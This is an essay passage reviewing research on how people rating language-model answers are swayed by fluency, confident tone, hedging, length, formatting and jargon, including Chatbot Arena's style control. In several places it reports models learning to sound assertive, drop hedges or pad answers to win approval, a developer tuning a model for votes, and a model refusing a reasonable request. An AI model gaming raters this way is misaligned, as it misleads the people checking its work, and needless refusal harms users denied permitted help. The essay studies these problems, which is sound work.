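A language model can write smooth, connected prose about a real drug or one it has made up, so readers can infer almost nothing from ease of reading beyond how often the model is right on that kind of question. On hard questions, it may not be right often. Suppose only 30% of the statements are true and people still accept 60% of both the true and the false ones. Out of 100 statements, they correctly accept 18 of the 30 true ones and correctly reject 28 of the 70 false ones, so they are right 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

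The defence has a further problem when a rater compares two answers. A high overall rate of truth may justify believing both, but it doesn't show which one is better. The rater can judge that from ease of reading only if good answers are easier to read than bad ones.

Nearly all current models write grammatically, so grammar no longer separates most answers. Several other differences in ease remain:

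- **Wording and sentence structure.** One answer may use shorter sentences or more common words than another. Leaving out an exception, such as a lower dose for people with kidney disease, also makes an answer easier to read and less accurate.
- **Familiar content.** A popular misconception may feel easier to accept than an unfamiliar correction.
- **Repetition within an answer.** A model may state a claim in its introduction and again in its summary. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia up to 27 times and found the largest gain at the second exposure.
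- **Repetition across answers.** A rater who ranks several answers to one prompt, as InstructGPT's raters did, could meet the same false claim several times within minutes.

The effect of repetition may not depend much on exact wording. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between word-for-word repetition and paraphrases, though only 16 of their 366 estimates involved paraphrases.

Ease of reading can also help raters, because a clear explanation leaves them more attention for checking it. Fort and Shulman offer some evidence for this. They gave 1,019 people an easy or difficult task before asking them to identify misinformation. People who found the task easier felt more capable of understanding current events, and those who felt more capable were better at spotting false information. But the experiment varied the difficulty of the earlier task, not of the false claims, so it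 doesn't show that people catch more errors in prose that reads smoothly.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues at Amazon (2024) apply the psychology to ratings of language models in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*. They warn that raters can mistake fluency for truth, and that researchers may then wrongly conclude that a model is as good as a doctor. In 9 of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, researchers measured factual correctness and completeness with rating scales that record people's impressions. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment that varies fluency, so it shows that raters have an opportunity to make this mistake, but not how often they do.

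### The halo effect

Elangovan and colleagues attribute the confusion of fluency with truth to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of particular qualities. The two effects can occur together, but they work differently. Fluency can change a person's judgment of a single sentence, such as one about the city of Osorno, even when they have no overall impression of the writer or answer. A halo can start from anything the rater likes. A warm greeting or a correct first paragraph might lead her to rate the whole answer higher for accuracy, completeness and safety.

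An answer with a friendly opening and a dense, accurate explanation could separate the halo effect from the effect of reading ease. A halo from the opening would raise the accuracy rating, while the difficulty of the explanation would lower it. Question order may also affect halos. InstructGPT's raters gave each answer an overall score before answering specific questions about it, so the first judgment could have influenced the rest.

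Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into separate factual claims and checking each one. This should weaken the halo effect, because the rater no longer scores accuracy from a general impression. Rewriting every claim as a short, plain sentence can also remove differences in style. A familiar false claim would still feel familiar, so the rater would have to look it up.

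## Confident tone as a sign of accuracy

"The dose is 20 mg" sounds more certain than "I think the dose is 20 mg." People often take certainty as a sign of knowledge, a shortcut that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price et al., 2004) describes it as assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

In each of three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks he gave a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct predictions students thought he had made.

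Confidence is a useful sign of accuracy when people are surer of the things they get right. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that this holds for eyewitnesses under good conditions. If the police run a fair line-up, a witness who confidently picks out the suspect at the first attempt is surprisingly accurate, and a hesitant one is much more likely to be wrong. An unfair line-up makes even confident identifications much less reliable. Similarly, how well a model's confident tone indicates accuracy depends on how the model was trained.

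### When confidence backfires

People can stop favoring a confident source once they learn it has made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) compared reactions to a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, people believed the confident witness more at first, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about how well a person's confidence matches the facts.

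In the first study in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, received advice and could then revise their guesses. The fictional advisers were either 85–100% sure or 25–35% sure, and either right or wrong on the first five photographs. Participants saw the true weight after each of those five. They rated confident advisers less credible than unsure ones when the advisers had been inaccurate (an average of 2.23 versus 2.84), but more credible when they had been accurate (4.00 versus 3.67).

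In the second study, 377 people did a similar task, but only some received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy. Sah and her co-authors measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it fully). Without feedback, people moved 0.93 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.60 towards unsure ones, regardless of how accurate the advisers were.

A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, and could earn at most two tickets from each photograph. They bought it about 22% of the time. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers had much more influence (0.83) than unsure ones (0.42). Among those who did, both kinds of adviser had equal influence, though these people may have been more careful to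 begin with.

A paid rater is usually in a similar position to the third group. She can look up a drug dose, but this takes time, and often nobody tells her later if a confident answer was wrong. Confidence can count against a wrong answer only if the rater learns of the error, and the study suggests that she is less likely to check when an answer sounds sure. The comparison is imperfect because the advisers stated their confidence as a percentage and each participant dealt with only one adviser.

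Checking facts may not be enough to make an adviser admit ignorance. Backus and Little (2018) model experts who want to look competent. Incompetent experts are more likely not to have an answer, so saying "I don't know" damages an expert's reputation. In the model, fact-checking with a penalty for errors never induces experts to admit ignorance. They become more likely to do so when the model takes the difficulty of the problem into account. By analogy, a rater who doesn't realize that a question is unanswerable may mistake an honest "I don't know" for a weak answer.

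### Errors in assertive answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how raters judge language models. First, one group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, while another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors, and inconsistencies with the material in the prompt, lowered it much less.

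They also found signs of a halo effect. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters an answer written for a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

For the main experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts of five models, all from 2023 or earlier. One instruction asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, and another for a cautious, defensive and uncertain one, as if the model didn't know the topic. Two more asked for simple or complex language. The models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated these for overall quality, for errors, and for assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also labelled 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

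The table shows the share of answers marked as containing each kind of error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistent with prompt: crowdworkers | Inconsistent with prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
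| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

When the instruction changed from cautious to assertive, the crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors and the researchers marked more. Even if every answer the crowdworkers marked really was wrong, they caught only about 9% of the assertive answers with factual errors, compared with 57% of the cautious ones. They were allowed to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

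The researchers' exact percentages are uncertain because they correspond to only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction, which makes 24.6% about 14 answers and 12.5% about 6. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers may also have contained fewer mistakes because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Still, the crowdworkers missed so many more errors in the assertive answers that a few disputed labels would not remove the difference.

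Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Different people gave the two ratings, so one rater's general impression can't explain the link. However, Hosking and his co-authors say it is hard to tell whether assertive answers are better or whether better answers seem more assertive. The link is even harder to interpret because raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good argument is persuasive whatever its tone.

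Some cautious answers were also worse, so marking them down does not show a bias towards confidence. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin.

Hosking and his co-authors also report that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways too.

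### What readers think the model knows

A model may have usable information about its own reliability that its prose doesn't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. A version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and internal confidence was the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false.

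Across two experiments, 301 people each read explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They couldn't see the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and his co-authors grouped these estimates into bands and calculated a calibration error:

Calibration error = sum over bands of (share of estimates in the band × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose readers are 90% sure of half the answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% sure of the other half, of which 50% are right. Their calibration error would be 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10, or 20 percentage points. Readers' actual error for GPT-3.5 was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from overconfidence in the model.

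Part of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions across the range of model confidence, including many the models were unsure of, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who expected a model's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

Another measure, which avoids this problem, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing.

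In the second experiment, the explanations opened with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose strongly with each step up in stated certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations made readers no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare answer and a statement of certainty.

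When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, calibration error fell and readers were better at spotting wrong answers. Steyvers and his co-authors estimated this after the fact, using only the ratings in which wording and confidence happened to match. But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to replace an answer they had come to doubt.

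This study measured what participants believed, not which explanation they preferred, so it doesn't show that a rater would choose the confident version in a comparison.

### How raters treat hedged answers

Preference data offers more direct evidence on approval. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

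But raters did not reward added certainty. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, and plain texts did better than emphatic ones. A model trained on the preference data would therefore learn to leave out "I'm not sure" but not to add "I'm certain". Leaving out the hedge may be enough to make an answer seem confident. In a trivia task that Zhou and her co-authors ran with 25 people, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

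The preference data doesn't prove that raters dislike hedging itself, because hedged answers may be worse. When Zhou and her co-authors asked nine models from 2023 or earlier to express their confidence, only 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. A rater who checked every fact could therefore reject hedged answers more often than confident ones. One of the four preference datasets is also labelled synthetic, so some of its choices may not have come from people.

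A better test would add a hedge to a correct answer and leave the rest unchanged. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did something similar with reward models and found that their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained uncertainty. Reward models learn from preference data, so this is consistent with raters penalizing hedging, but it doesn't measure raters directly.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment in which first-person hedges in search answers made users' own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the model's answers and their willingness to act on them. If those users had rated the model's answers by how confident they felt in them, they would have given the hedged answers lower ratings, even though those answers helped them more.

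Hedging doesn't always reduce trust, though. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty produced more trust and satisfaction than too much or too little confidence. In an exploratory analysis, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people's confidence in an AI's answers was lowest when the system displayed no uncertainty information, averaging 3.24 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for the display that scored highest. These participants saw a purpose-built display, so the result may not apply to a model that writes "I'm not sure".

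How users respond to hedges probably depends on whether the hedges appear on the replies that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers first added hedges to only the wrong replies. Acceptance of these replies fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct replies barely changed. The researchers then placed hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, which flagged 42 replies, 13 of them correct. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on flagged wrong replies and 18 on correct ones, but neither change was statistically significant.

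Older models rarely expressed uncertainty unprompted. Zhou and her co-authors found that only 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt when the prompt did not ask for one. None of these studies shows how well the leading models of 2026 express uncertainty.

### When hedging makes an answer worse

A model that reliably gets the capital of Mauritania right should just answer "Nouakchott". Adding "I'm not sure, but maybe" would make the answer longer and lead the reader to check it needlessly.

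Zhou and her co-authors measured this loss in a scored version of their trivia task. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Relying on an answer with probability p of being correct therefore earns an average of 2p − 1 points. If a hedge makes players look up an answer with a 95% chance of being correct, they forgo an average of 0.9 points. If the answer has only a 30% chance of being correct, the same hedge saves them an average of 0.4 points.

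Each player went through 50 questions and received feedback after each one. When the AI hedged five correct answers among the first 20 questions, players chose correctly 66% of the time in the rounds with misplaced hedges. When it instead gave five wrong answers confidently, players chose correctly 76% of the time in the corresponding rounds, so unnecessary hedging did more harm at first than misplaced confidence.

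But the players who had seen unnecessary hedges recovered almost completely once the AI's wording matched its accuracy. They made the right choice 98% of the time in the later rounds, compared with 86% for those who had seen confident errors. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 25 people and the study excluded the lowest-scoring fifth as possible spammers.

Raters are often right to mark down a hedge on an easy question. To test whether they are biased against hedging, researchers would need questions the model often gets wrong, where a hedge gives the reader useful information.

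## Length and formatting as signs of thoroughness

A rater can see how long an answer is, and whether it has headings and bullet points, before reading it. Length and tidy structure are often signs of a thorough answer. But psychologists found in the 1980s that the number of arguments alone can persuade people who have little reason to examine them.

In an experiment that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1984, people who appeared to be relying on a rule of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), who describe the experiment in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, add that noticing whether arguments are good often takes careful reading, so quality should matter little to people who use such a rule.

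Other work by Petty and Cacioppo supports this. *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, summarizes Petty and Cacioppo's finding that argument quality influenced highly involved people but not less involved ones. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The arguments mattered more to students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorsers mattered more to those who were less involved.

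A user who asks about her own medication has a stake in the answer. A paid rater comparing two replies to a stranger's question has less at stake, but examining them is her job, so it is unclear whether she judges more like someone with a high stake or a low one. Nine arguments may also contain more good reasons than three, in which case it is no mistake to find them more convincing. The same difficulty in separating length from quality complicates most of the evidence on length in model outputs.

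### What people choose

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It also examined about 170,000 verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4, the judge in an automated test called AlpacaEval. The table shows the answers' average length and the share that contained each feature.

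| | Chosen by people | Rejected by people | Chosen by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 1.99% | 1.40% |
| Link | 1.20% | 1.08% | 1.58% | 1.32% |

The answers people chose were about 20% longer on average than those they rejected. About 63% of Arena answers with bold text won their comparison, as did about 55% of those with lists. These figures understate how often a formatted answer beat an unformatted one, because pairs in which both answers use the same formatting always add one winner and one loser, which pulls the percentages toward 50%.

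Zhang and colleagues conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. The human votes lean slightly towards both, but emojis appeared in only about 360 chosen answers and 310 rejected ones, too few to tell whether people prefer them. The table also doesn't compare people with GPT-4 fairly, because they judged different answers. In AlpacaEval, each model's answer is compared with one written by GPT-4 itself.

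To isolate the effect of each formatting feature, the researchers removed it from answers and left everything else the same. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis about 87% of the time. They ran this test only on AI judges and reward models, so it doesn't show how people would have chosen. Feuer (2025) likewise found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that AI judges put style above factual accuracy and safety.

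A reward model can learn to favour formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on preference data after removing every example with a list, and it preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the answer with a list was always preferred, equal to 0.7% of the original data, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

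When one answer is much longer than the other, people tend to vote for the longer one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from the votes of people using the company's chat application. Answers that were 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. The figures don't add up to 100% because users could also call both answers good or both bad.

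Users even favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users took the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Steyvers and his co-authors found more direct evidence that length can mislead. Longer explanations made their readers more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

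### Predicting a choice without the content

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how well they could predict human preferences without looking at what the raters were judging. The raters had watched a video clip and picked the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Each pair of descriptions came from two different AI systems, out of seven in total. After dropping ties, 1,625 pairs remained.

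A simple statistical model that used only the length of each description and the name of the system that wrote it scored 65.8 on a measure of predictive accuracy where guessing gets about 50. A much larger AI judge that received the descriptions, video frames and sound scored 66.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the simple model's predictive power came from the system's name, which scored 65.5 alone, while length alone scored 56.1.

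A system's name is not a feature of style, but it can be inferred from the writing. Using only the words of a description, a classifier identified the source 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, so a judge that recognizes the source can do fairly well by always choosing the system with the higher win rate.

The audit shows that a high score on this test is no evidence that an AI judge has checked the descriptions against the video. It doesn't show that the people who made the choices were responding to style. Some systems may win more often because they describe emotions better, and Yang and colleagues say their results don't imply that human preferences are inherently stylistic. People also chose against the system with the better record in about a third of the pairs.

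An earlier version of the dataset is even harder to interpret. It contained 574 pairs written by two systems, and only one pair had descriptions of similar length. Length alone and the system's name alone each scored 79.7. If one system nearly always writes more and also wins more often, we can't tell from the votes whether people liked the extra length or something else about that system's descriptions.

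### Adjusting leaderboards for style

Public leaderboards have many more models and votes, which lets their operators estimate the effect of length separately from the overall strength of each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS started and which is now a company called Arena, did this. The method, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

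P(A wins) = sigmoid(sA − sB + g·z)

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and g is the weight voters appear to give that difference. The sigmoid function in the original formula turns a gap in scores into a probability. A regression finds the strengths and the value of g that best fit the votes.

For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives about 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but about 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalizes these values so that the weights of different features are comparable.

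The published estimate of g for length was 0.249. If two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer than its rival therefore wins with a probability of sigmoid(0.249), or about 56%. The weights for formatting were far smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One extra unit of bold text would raise an even chance to only about 50.5%.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weights rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that tend to contain them. Length could also explain most of the gaps Zhang and colleagues found in the human votes, because their counts don't control for it.

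Some models' ranks changed a great deal:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Small effects can move a model many places on a leaderboard because neighbouring models have similar scores. On the usual Elo scale, a weight of 0.249 is worth about 43 points. In November 2026, only 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026).

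Scale AI found similar shifts among newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to write long answers, dropped from 5th to 10th when the company controlled for length. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from 9th to 5th when the company controlled for formatting.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, as classified by a Gemini model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this Llama version was customized to optimize for human preference. Their statement shows that a developer had tuned a model to win votes,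 but not which features Meta adjusted.

### How far the estimates carry over

How much length affects votes depends on what people are asking for and who is voting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the company stopped adjusting the search leaderboard for style by default.

The voters can be unusual too. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arena run by the French government, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of its data is in French. Voters are unpaid volunteers who don't need an account. Schools and universities use the site heavily, which may be why about a third of the prompts concern science and education. For reasons like these, the researchers call the site's rankings indicative rather than definitive.

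A student may like a long answer because it explains each step, while someone at work may want only the result. After each vote, compar:IA shows an estimate of the energy the models used, based partly on how much text they produced. Regular users could learn from this that long answers use more energy and start to rate them lower. It would therefore be risky to apply the length weight of 0.249, estimated from Chatbot Arena in 2024, to compar:IA or to paid raters working from detailed instructions.

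### When the longer answer is better

Even on the site where LMSYS estimated it, the weight on length is not a measure of bias. Let v be what an extra unit of length is really worth to the reader, and b the additional credit that raters give it by mistake. The regression estimates only their sum:

g = v + b

A value of 0.25 could mean that the extra length is worth 0.25 and raters have no bias. It could also mean that the length is worth nothing and the bias is 0.25, or that the length wastes the reader's time (v = −0.10) and the bias is 0.35. All three produce the same votes, so collecting more votes wouldn't show which is true.

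The regression includes a separate strength for each model, so g doesn't simply reflect a tendency of better models to write more. The estimate comes mainly from whether a model wins more often on prompts where its answer is unusually long compared with its rival's.

But a model may write more on some prompts because it has more useful things to say. If one model refuses a reasonable request in two sentences and the other fulfils it in two pages, most users will vote for the second, and the regression will attribute part of that win to length. LMSYS's example is a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

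Style control can therefore penalize a model for being thorough. One model's answers about medicines might be longer because they include the lower dose for people with kidney disease, and another's because they end by repeating their opening. The adjustment takes the same amount off both per unit of length. The adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted, not which model is more useful.

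Some people would also object to treating style as something to remove. According to a chapter published by Manning, style is intertwined with information, and RLHF has delivered something of value if it makes models more fun to use. That argument is a weak defence of length that only makes an answer look complete, especially since longer answers take more work to check and models trained on approval have tended to write more.

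An experiment could separate v from b by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could take a correct answer and make two longer versions, one that adds a useful fact and one that adds a paragraph repeating what the answer already says. If raters preferred the repetitive version to the original, they would be rewarding length that added no information. Researchers could then have other people use the original and the repetitive version for a task, to check whether the repetition helped. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

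*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the emotion-description audit, came closer to such an experiment by having crowdworkers, experts and AI judges compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Marking down a very short answer can be reasonable, since it may leave out something the reader needs, but rating it below a wrong answer is harder to justify. Collecting separate ratings for qualities such as factual accuracy, instead of one overall verdict, significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations but not the crowdworkers'.

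## Jargon, citations and technical detail as signs of expertise

A rater who can't judge an answer about kidney disease can still see that it uses a specialist's vocabulary, gives a figure to one decimal place and cites a journal. The authority heuristic is the habit of treating such signs of expertise as evidence that a claim is true. It overlaps with the confidence heuristic, but an answer can trigger one without the other. For example, "This may be early glomerulonephritis" uses a specialist's term but expresses uncertainty.

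Technical vocabulary is normally a good sign of expertise because people learn it mainly by studying a subject or working in it. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) cites research in which students who used more long words in class assignments also got better exam grades. But a term can name something without explaining it. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites a study in which people preferred explanations that added an empty label for the phenomenon.

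A reference normally means that the writer has read something relevant, and it lets the reader check the claim. A human author who invents one risks embarrassment. A language model can cite a real page that doesn't support the claim, or a paper that doesn't exist, and it loses approval only if the rater checks the citation.

Specific detail is a good sign of expertise in people, who tend to stay vague when they are bluffing, but a model can produce an exact figure as easily as a rough one, whether or not it is right. If an answer contains four details, each with an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all four are correct is about 66%. So unless detail shows that the writer knows the subject, each added detail should make a reader less sure that the whole answer is right.

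### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant science makes a weak explanation more satisfying. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of the examples, in which participants read an explanation of why people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which explains nothing further.

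The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Novices and students rated the bad explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience. Experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when they included it.

Adding a sentence of neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, which could itself raise the rating. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two effects with 322 participants and found that length and neuroscience independently raised satisfaction. They then asked 255 people to compare good and bad explanations directly, as a rater compares two answers. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people generally picked the good explanation, except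 when only the bad one contained neuroscience. This exception matters for preference data because a rater who relies on the neuroscience as a sign of quality would then choose the worse answer.

A further experiment in the same series found that any mention of the brain was enough to produce the effect, even without jargon. So part of the effect may come from the prestige of the science rather than from difficult words. Pictures seem to add little. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reported ten replications of an earlier study with nearly 2,000 people and found that a brain image had little or no effect on how credible people found the accompanying text.

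The effect of written neuroscience has held up better, but it is modest. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments and about 13,800 participants, in which Bennett and McLaughlin found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. In Väth and colleagues' own preregistered online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise. The gap in ratings between good and bad explanations was surprisingly small.

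Their classroom results showed the opposite pattern. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the point-of-view example on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. These results come from only one example and varied a lot between years, so they don't overturn the other findings, but they suggest that padding may annoy readers with some scientific training.

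Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food-sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. He randomly chose one and added a sentence introducing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

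| Field of degree | People | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The equation had no detectable benefit among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The medical group was too small to show whether it had one there. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 papers as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

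Eriksson thinks this happened because people without mathematical training can't evaluate an equation and are in awe of mathematics. He didn't test this explanation, and he notes that the groups may have differed in other ways. He also mentions the anthropologist Dan Sperber's "guru effect", the tendency in any field to be impressed by what one doesn't understand. If Sperber is right, raters could be vulnerable to any technical vocabulary they haven't learned.

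### The Dr. Fox lecture

The Dr. Fox study is the best-known demonstration of empty expertise and the hardest to interpret. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a professional actor to play an expert called Dr. Fox, and published the results in 1973. His lecture was titled "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", according to EdCentral's *The Dr Fox Effect*. According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the researchers hypothesized that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even if its content was meaningless.

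Three audiences totalling 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, gave an actor's presentation overwhelmingly positive evaluations. According to a critique quoted by Didau, the actor's nonverbal behaviour "completely masked a meaningless, jargon-filled, and confused presentation". But the actor combined false credentials, lively delivery and jargon, so the study can't show how much the jargon contributed.

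A good evaluation also doesn't prove that the audience thought it had learned anything. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video and found high ratings in every sample. The students enjoyed the video but didn't believe that they had learned from it. A single overall score can therefore hide the distinction between enjoying a lecture and learning from it, which people make when asked. A rater might likewise give an impressive answer a high overall score while doubting that it taught her much.

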